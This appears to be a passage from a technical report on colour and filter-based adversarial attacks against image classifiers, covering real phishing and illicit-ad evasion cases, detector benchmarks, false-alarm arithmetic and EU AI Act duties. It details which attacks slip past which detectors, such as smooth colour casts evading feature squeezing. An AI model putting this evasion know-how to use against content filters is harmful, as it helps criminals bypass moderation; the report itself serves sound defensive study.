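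Simulators let researchers repeat a test from many angles, but a pattern can behave unrealistically in them. *ALLUDE* (2026) notes that researchers often paste the pattern onto the finished picture, so it doesn't respond to the scene's lighting. Such a pattern can fail once the simulator lights it properly. Real photographs avoid this problem, but *AdvScene* (2026) points out that researchers can't move the camera in a photograph to test the same patch from another position.

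Fooling one component may also not change how the car drives. A driving system tracks objects over time and plans ahead, so it can recover from missed detections. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks could make more than 70% of detections fail without changing the full system's behaviour.

### Colour changes on a real street

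Conversely, small errors in a model can lead to large errors on the road. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested a full-size Volkswagen Passat on a public street at 20 km/h. A neural network steered the car using camera images that a program altered before the network received them. The network predicts a steering command, so it is neither a classifier nor a detector. The alterations were ordinary distortions at five strengths, not optimised to cause errors.

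The researchers also measured the error each distortion caused on recorded images. The table compares this error, averaged over all distortion strengths, with the results of driving on the street.

| Change to the images | Average steering error on recordings | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| White balance | 0.01 | Finished at full strength |
| Greyscale | 0.12 | Finished at full strength |
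| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Steered too far at the three highest strengths |
| Fewer colour levels | 0.65 | Steered too far at full strength |
| Histogram equalisation, which spreads out the tones | 0.65 | Finished at full strength, but with unsteady steering |
| False colour | 1.76 | Collisions at the three highest strengths |

JPEG compression caused about half as much error as histogram equalisation on the recordings but led to worse driving on the street. One reason is that each steering mistake on the street changes the camera's next images. The car apparently drove only once at most settings, so some of these results may be due to chance. Even so, the error rate on recordings is a poor guide to which colour changes endanger a vehicle.

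### What cameras and platforms do to an image

A physical pattern reaches a classifier only after the camera has processed it. An uploaded file skips the attacker's camera but may pass through a platform's own processing. Each step can weaken an attack or leave it intact:

- Exposure sets the overall brightness, and the sensor cuts off anything above its maximum. If two patches have brightness 0.5 and 0.7, doubling the exposure turns both into 1.0, and the pattern they formed disappears.
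- Automatic white balance tries to remove the tint of the light. Suppose a warm lamp gives an image average red, green and blue levels of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. A simple version multiplies red by 0.83 and blue by 1.25, which brings all three averages to 0.5. This would undo much of an attack that tints the whole scene, but not one that gives each object a different colour.
- Resizing averages neighbouring pixels. Fine noise that alternates between +4/255 and −4/255 averages to zero, while a broad rise of 40/255 in one colour stays at 40/255.
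- JPEG compression often stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, so thin coloured lines fade, but a colour cast over a whole wall survives.

Broad colour changes should survive being uploaded to a platform better than they survive being photographed, because white balance acts while the camera is making the picture and can't correct a tint added to the file later. White balance can also distort colours. If a large orange surface fills most of the view, the correction may turn everything else blue.

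An attacker who knows roughly what processing to expect can plan for it, as Xiao and colleagues did with a blur. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026) tested this approach on classifiers that separate AI-generated images from photographs. They optimised noise to fool the classifiers, on average, after random resizing, compression and screenshot effects. The noise changed pixel values by at most 16/255 of their range and covered only a strip spanning 22% of the image's height.

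For a classifier built on CLIP, the share of generated images that passed as real rose from 5.5% to 78%. The 78% is doubtful because half of the images in the study were generated, so missing 78% of those would limit accuracy to 61%, but the paper lists 88.5%. Another analysis in the paper gives a rise from 1.0% to 35.6% and an accuracy of 82%, which are consistent with each other. The experiment simulated the platform processing, so it shows that such attacks can survive plausible processing, but not that they survive any particular platform. It did not include changes to colour or texture.

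### Altered images that criminals have used

The closest thing to a documented incident comes from phishing, in which criminals imitate a company's website to steal passwords. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, worked with large companies on three case studies and published screenshots of 100 phishing pages that had evaded detection. Ying Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, explain that in July 2022 the pages got past a commercial detector that used machine learning to judge visual similarity. Some pages had blurry logos and others had patterns added to the background.

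Real attackers made these visible edits to an image to fool a system in use. The same company's detector missed more than 9,000 phishing pages in one month, but only some of them contained such edits, so the total doesn't measure how common the method was.

Ying Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the pages still fooled people, in two studies with a total of 470 participants. People spotted the real evasive pages more often than ordinary phishing pages. Visible edits can therefore reduce the number of victims, although nobody sees a page that the detector blocks. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so they were probably more alert than usual.

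*Stealthy Porn* (Kan Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) examined pornographic images that criminals had used to advertise illegal services online, altering them to evade filters that classify images as explicit or not. There were more than 4,000 images, according to Class Central's description of the conference talk. The researchers' slides list noise, odd shapes, transparent boxes and colour among the images' features, and describe one advertisement that got past an illicit-content detector.

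Colour was one of several changes in these advertisements. To measure its effect, researchers would have to restore the original colours and run the images through the same filter. No public report seems to document an attacker fooling a deployed classifier with a recolouring or photo filter optimised against it.

### What the lack of reports can show

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues couldn't identify anyone who computes gradients to attack a real system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about attacks on computer networks, but it relies on work by Apruzzese and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence.

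Attackers have good reasons to prefer simple edits. They rarely have the model's weights, and *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) notes that they have to get past a whole system rather than a single model. If blurring a logo works, a phisher has no reason to do anything harder. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real cases, mainly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE, and found that some were the work of academics with no malicious aim. Public lists of incidents can therefore give the impression that attackers prefer more complex methods.

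The lack of public reports is weak evidence that optimised colour attacks are rare. A successful attack does not trigger the filter. A moderator who sees the picture may mistake it for an ordinary user's edit, and a company that recognises an attack may choose not to publish it. Suppose someone notices 10% of attacks, recognises half of those as deliberate and publishes a fifth of the recognised ones. Each attack then has a 1% chance of becoming public, and the chance that none of 100 attacks has become public is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

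The phishing and advertising evidence also dates from 2022 or earlier, and these attacks have since become easier to make. Fast Company Middle East reports that Swearingen used AI throughout the noRecognition project, and TechSpot reports that he ran it from home. Evidence that attackers didn't bother with optimisation a few years ago is therefore a poor guide to what they do now.

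## Tests of detectors and what they imply for monitoring

A detector flags suspicious images without changing the classifier, and the operator can block those images or send them to a person. Most published detectors look for traces of faint noise, and several do much worse on colour changes or diffusion-based edits. When attacks are rare, even a good detector can raise more false alerts than true ones.

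### Filtering the image and classifying it again

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed a simple check. The detector classifies an image, applies a mild filter such as light smoothing or fewer colour levels, and classifies the result. An ordinary photograph should get nearly the same answer twice. Adversarial noise often doesn't survive the filter, so the answer changes. The score is the total change in the class probabilities:

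score(x) = Σᵢ |F(x)ᵢ − F(g(x))ᵢ|

Here F gives the probabilities and g is the filter. Suppose an attacked picture of a dog gets 0.70 for "cat", 0.20 for "dog" and 0.10 for "fox". If the filter removes the noise and the probabilities become 0.15, 0.75 and 0.10, the score is 0.55 + 0.55 + 0 = 1.10. If the attacker instead used a smooth colour change that survives the filter, the probabilities might become 0.66, 0.23 and 0.11. The score is then 0.08, which an unaltered photograph could easily reach.

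A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports that feature squeezing detected Carlini and Wagner's attack with 98.8% accuracy on handwritten digits and 87.5% on CIFAR-10. The original paper's claims cover only attackers who don't know that feature squeezing is being used.

Shamsabadi and colleagues tried the same idea on ColorFool and six other attacks. They filtered each image in 14 ways, using fewer colour levels, smoothing and JPEG compression, and set each filter's threshold to flag 5% of unaltered images. The table gives results for scene photographs altered to fool ResNet-50.

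| Attack | Limit on the change | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Smallest L2 change it can find | 99% |
| Repeated gradient-sign steps | L-infinity | 95% |
| SparseFool | Few pixels | 89% |
| Gradient-sign steps, averaged over shifted copies | L-infinity | 81% |
| ColorFool without protected colours | None on pixels | 28% |
| Hue and saturation shift | None on pixels | 27% |
| ColorFool | None on pixels | 25% |

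They attribute the gap to the scale of the changes, since broad colour casts survive smoothing and compression better than fine noise. Yuan and colleagues suspect the same cause for a similar result. In 60.1% of cases, Natural Color Fool misled a network that removes noise from its own internal features.

Even the 25% detection rate may overstate how well the detector works against colour attacks, because the paper gives a false-alarm rate for each filter but not for all 14 together. If any one filter could trigger an alert, and the filters erred independently, they would flag 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, of unaltered images. Their errors surely overlap, so the real rate would be lower, but if it were near 25%, the check would be useless against colour attacks. The comparison between attacks still holds, because the thresholds were the same for all of them.

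Other transformations may work better. The detector in *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) makes ten copies of each image with flips, small shifts, brightness changes, blur, covered patches and compression, then measures how much the network's answers and internal features vary. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.96 on one-step gradient noise, 0.94 on PGD and 0.89 on "functional" attacks, which alter texture, material or context. The gap between noise and functional attacks is much smaller than ColorFool's, but one part of the detector was trained on examples of every kind of attack in the test, so the results don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

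Changing an image's tint might expose colour attacks better than smoothing does, because it disturbs the property that the attacker adjusted. But Hosseini and Poovendran found that random hue shifts also change the classifier's labels for many unaltered images, so this check would raise false alarms.

### Comparing the answers of several models

An operator can also run a second classifier and raise an alert when the two give different labels. This catches attacks that don't transfer to the second classifier, such as most gradient-sign noise. Colour attacks and diffusion edits transfer more often, so the monitor could miss many of them if both classifiers give the same wrong label.

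Classifiers also disagree on unaltered images. In the ColorFool tests by Shamsabadi and colleagues, ResNet-50 labelled 72.6% of the unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly and ResNet-18 labelled 64.9%. ResNet-50 was therefore right and ResNet-18 wrong on at least 7.7% of them, so a monitor that flagged every disagreement would raise at least 77,000 alerts per million images. More accurate models would disagree less, as would models that only choose between "allowed" and "banned".

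### Distance from the usual inputs

Some detectors record where ordinary images lie in a network's feature space and flag outliers. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to vision-language models and argue that adversarial changes push images into regions that ordinary images don't occupy. A plausible edit may not do this. For example, repainting a blue car red moves the picture towards other photographs of red cars.

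A strong colour cast is easier to detect by measuring distances between images. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes AdvColor, which shines coloured light on a printed face so that a classifier takes it for a live person. Of two detectors tested on it, DeepDetector had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. The other reached 0.71 using local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which examines how an image's nearest neighbours are spaced. The paper suggests that LID did better because the coloured light shifts the pixel values far from normal.

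Changes that follow the structure of an image seem to be harder to detect. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP to measure how closely an image matches ten descriptions, such as "An image with unnatural texture", and compares the results with those for 200 clean images. For attacks on the vision transformer DeiT-S, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99 for most gradient noise, but only 0.77 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.79 for DeepFool. Krakover and colleagues found that these two attacks concentrate their changes along the edges of objects. Both attacks also look for the smallest possible change, so the size of the changes, as well as their structure, may explain the lower scores. All the attacks tested used pixel norms.

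In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on two diffusion attacks, DiffAttack and Diff-PGD. The table gives AUROC on 100 ImageNet classes.

| Detector | PGD noise | DiffAttack | Diff-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPSAD | 0.999 | 0.470 | 0.151 |
| SPAD | 0.985 | 0.886 | 0.888 |
| DIRE | Not reported | 0.910 | 0.914 |
| Perturbation Forgery | 0.991 | 0.922 | 0.922 |

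The detector EPSAD was almost perfect on PGD noise but far worse than guessing on Diff-PGD, where it usually scored the attacked images as more normal than the unaltered ones. EPSAD relies on a diffusion model to recognise attacks, so it may score another diffusion model's output as normal.

Wang and colleagues propose a detector called Perturbation Forgery. To train it, they measure the statistics of one-step gradient noise, vary them at random, and add the resulting noise to half of the training images. They add it only along edges in the parts of the image that stand out, because diffusion attacks tend to concentrate their changes there. When they dropped the restriction to edges, the AUROC on DiffAttack fell from 0.92 to 0.52. These results may not carry over to smooth colour changes, which lie mostly away from edges.

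The researchers also attacked the classifier and the detector together on CIFAR-10, and the detector's AUROC against PGD fell from above 0.99 to 0.92. The drop is modest, but their iterative attacks take only ten steps, and an attacker who used more could well do better.

DIRE was built to recognise images made by diffusion models, so it would probably also flag pictures edited with AI for legitimate reasons. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reports that noise of at most 8/255 cut the accuracy of DIRE and two similar detectors to nearly zero.

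### Drift in colour and texture

Operators can also track averages over time, such as the redness of incoming images or the amount of fine texture in them, but a few attacks barely change these averages. Suppose redness, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a standard deviation of 0.1 across images. The daily average of a million images then varies by chance with a standard error of 0.1/√1,000,000, or 0.0001. If 100 attackers each raise the redness of one image by 0.2, the daily average rises by 0.00002, a fifth of the standard error.

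The same 100 pictures are easy to detect if they all come from one camera that takes 1,000 pictures a day, because they raise that camera's average by 0.02, about six times the standard error of 0.003. The real error would be larger because neighbouring frames share the same light, but tracking colour separately for each camera or account still makes sense.

Attackers are easier to detect when they reuse a colour. In the AdvColor experiments, many of the optimised colours were similar shades of purple, and one fixed colour fooled the classifier in 95% of photographs at one lighting angle. Random colours fooled two commercial systems 10.6% and 3.2% of the time. The more resistant system often rejected faces in coloured light before its main check, which suggests that a simple lighting test helps at a fixed camera.

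Drift also has many innocent causes, such as sunsets, a new phone model or a newly popular filter. An attacker who gives every picture a different natural-looking palette may cause no drift.

### VoteAlign

Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, published in November, describe one of the newest detectors. It protects a CLIP classifier and reuses the features that CLIP computes anyway, so it adds only 2.6 milliseconds per image. It works as follows:

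1. It takes CLIP's internal description of the image after the 4th, 8th and 12th of its 12 processing blocks. Each description has 768 numbers.
2. Three small models score the image for signs of attack. Two use all three descriptions, and one uses only the last.
3. It puts the scores on a common scale and averages them.
4. A linear classifier checks the same features separately.
5. It flags the image only if the average exceeds a threshold and the linear classifier also answers "attack".

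For the average score S, the rule is

S(x) = (1/3) Σⱼ (sⱼ(x) − bⱼ)/aⱼ, flag if S(x) > τ and d(x) > 0

Here sⱼ is the score from model j, and bⱼ and aⱼ are its typical value and spread on ordinary images. The linear classifier's output is d, and τ is the threshold.

The three models were trained on 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images. Two of them had extra training on the ordinary images that looked most like attacks, because those cause the false alarms. To choose the threshold τ, Wan and Yang scored 50,000 other ordinary images and aimed for a false alarm rate of at most 0.1%. That rate would allow 50 of the images to exceed the threshold, but they set it so that only about 38 did, to allow for chance variation in the sample.

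The next table compares detectors with thresholds set in the same way. The false-alarm column is based on 100,000 ordinary photographs, and the other columns give the share of successful attacks each detector caught. APGD-DLR is a gradient attack with a different loss, and TTP is a detector that compares CLIP's output before and after adding a border to the image.

| Detector | False alarms | PGD, 40 steps | APGD-DLR | AutoAttack |
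|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0.079% | 21.5% | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| GeoDetect, adapted | 0.096% | 22.3% | 12.6% | 26.7% |
| TTP | 0.089% | 95.6% | 59.1% | 99.6% |
| VoteAlign | 0.027% | 99.97% | 99.5% | 100% |

VoteAlign raised 27 false alarms and missed one of 3,066 PGD attacks. Compared with using the average score alone, the linear check cut false alarms by 62% and missed almost no additional attacks.

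These results cover only attacks that stayed within an L-infinity limit of 3/255, the same limit as in training, and targeted only the classifier. An attacker who also tried to lower the detector's score might evade detection much more often. A hue shift can change pixel values by many times that limit, and nothing in VoteAlign's training resembled a smooth colour change. Nobody has reported testing whether VoteAlign would flag one.

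The same study shows how much a detector can depend on the images used to set its threshold. The adapted version of GeoDetect was meant to flag 0.5% of ordinary images, but with a threshold set on ImageNet it flagged 57% of satellite photographs. Resetting the threshold on satellite photographs cut false alarms to 0.2%, but also cut the share of attacks caught from 84% to 29%.

### How false alarms add up

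Suppose a platform receives a million images a day, 100 of them attacked, and its detector catches 90% of the attacks. The share of alerts that are real depends on the attack rate r, the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f:

share of true alerts = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
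| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each alert, the first detector creates 84 hours of work a day and the last creates about an hour and a half. At its measured rates, VoteAlign would raise 100 true alerts and 270 false ones a day, if all the attacks were of the kind in its tests. A re-filtering check that caught 25% of colour attacks with 5% false alarms would raise 25 true alerts and 50,000 false ones a day. GPT-4o, which Fazlija and colleagues tried as a first check, failed to rate 4.2% of real photographs as real, which would be 42,000 images a day.

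A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks when the false-alarm rate must be low. If the scores of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 catches 37% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and only 4% at a rate of 0.01%. Operators therefore need to know the detection rate at the false-alarm rate they can tolerate.

Running a detector only where attacks are more common helps as much as using a better detector. Suppose 10,000 of the million images come from accounts that upload many versions of the same picture, and all 100 attacks are among them. The detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would then give 90 true alerts and 99 false ones if it checked only those images.

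Requiring two detectors to agree can also reduce false alarms. If each catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of benign images, and their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.01% of benign images and 81% of attacks. In practice, the same heavily filtered photographs may trigger both, which would remove much of the benefit.

### Running a monitor

For a detector test to be useful, testers should state which transformations it covers, such as hue shifts, lightness curves, popular app filters, texture transfer and diffusion edits, as well as noise within a norm bound. For each transformation, they should compare how often the detector flags images edited with settings found by an attacker's search and images given the same edit at ordinary settings. If it flags both equally often, it has learned to recognise the edit rather than the attack.

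Clean test images should include filtered ones in realistic proportions. If a site receives a million uploads a day, 5% of them have an innocent filter, and the detector flags a tenth of those, it raises 5,000 false alerts a day from filtered images alone. The test set also has to be large. Even if the detector raises no false alarms during the test, a tester needs about 30,000 clean images to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%.

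Operators should keep raw images as well as labels and scores. Resizing and compression can destroy the evidence of an attack, and operators can run a new detector on old traffic only if they still have the original files. But a million images a day, at 2 megabytes each, take up 2 terabytes of storage daily, and many show people who haven't agreed to long storage. A reasonable compromise is to keep every flagged image and a small random sample of the rest for a limited time.

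Human reviewers should see some of the classifier's confident answers as well as the doubtful ones, because attacks such as cAdv can leave the classifier confident in the wrong label. Random review will usually miss rare attacks, since a daily sample of 1,000 from the million would contain an attacked image only about one day in ten. It can reveal broader failures, though, such as a popular filter that makes the classifier miss banned content. To find attacks, reviewers should draw extra images from groups with unusual colours or repeated uploads.

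### Standards and legal duties

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, last revised in 2025. The taxonomy uses the term "evasion attacks" for changes to a deployed model's input, and classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. The guidance is voluntary, but it gives companies a common vocabulary for stating what a monitor is meant to catch.

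The EU's AI Act creates duties mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. It also calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. This wording isn't limited to small pixel changes, so it can cover recolouring and filters, but the article sets no minimum detection rate. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, in proportion to the risk.

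These duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). These include many uses of biometrics and AI in law enforcement. Other high-risk systems, mainly AI built into regulated products, have until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year of full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mostly buy time.

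An ordinary content filter on a social platform is probably not high-risk under the Act, so its operator may have no duty under these articles. Even where the Act applies, the minimum records it requires may not be enough to investigate an attack. For systems that identify people remotely, Article 12 requires logs to include the input images that led to a match. Someone who evades identification produces no match, so this rule doesn't require anyone to keep the image an investigator would most want to see.
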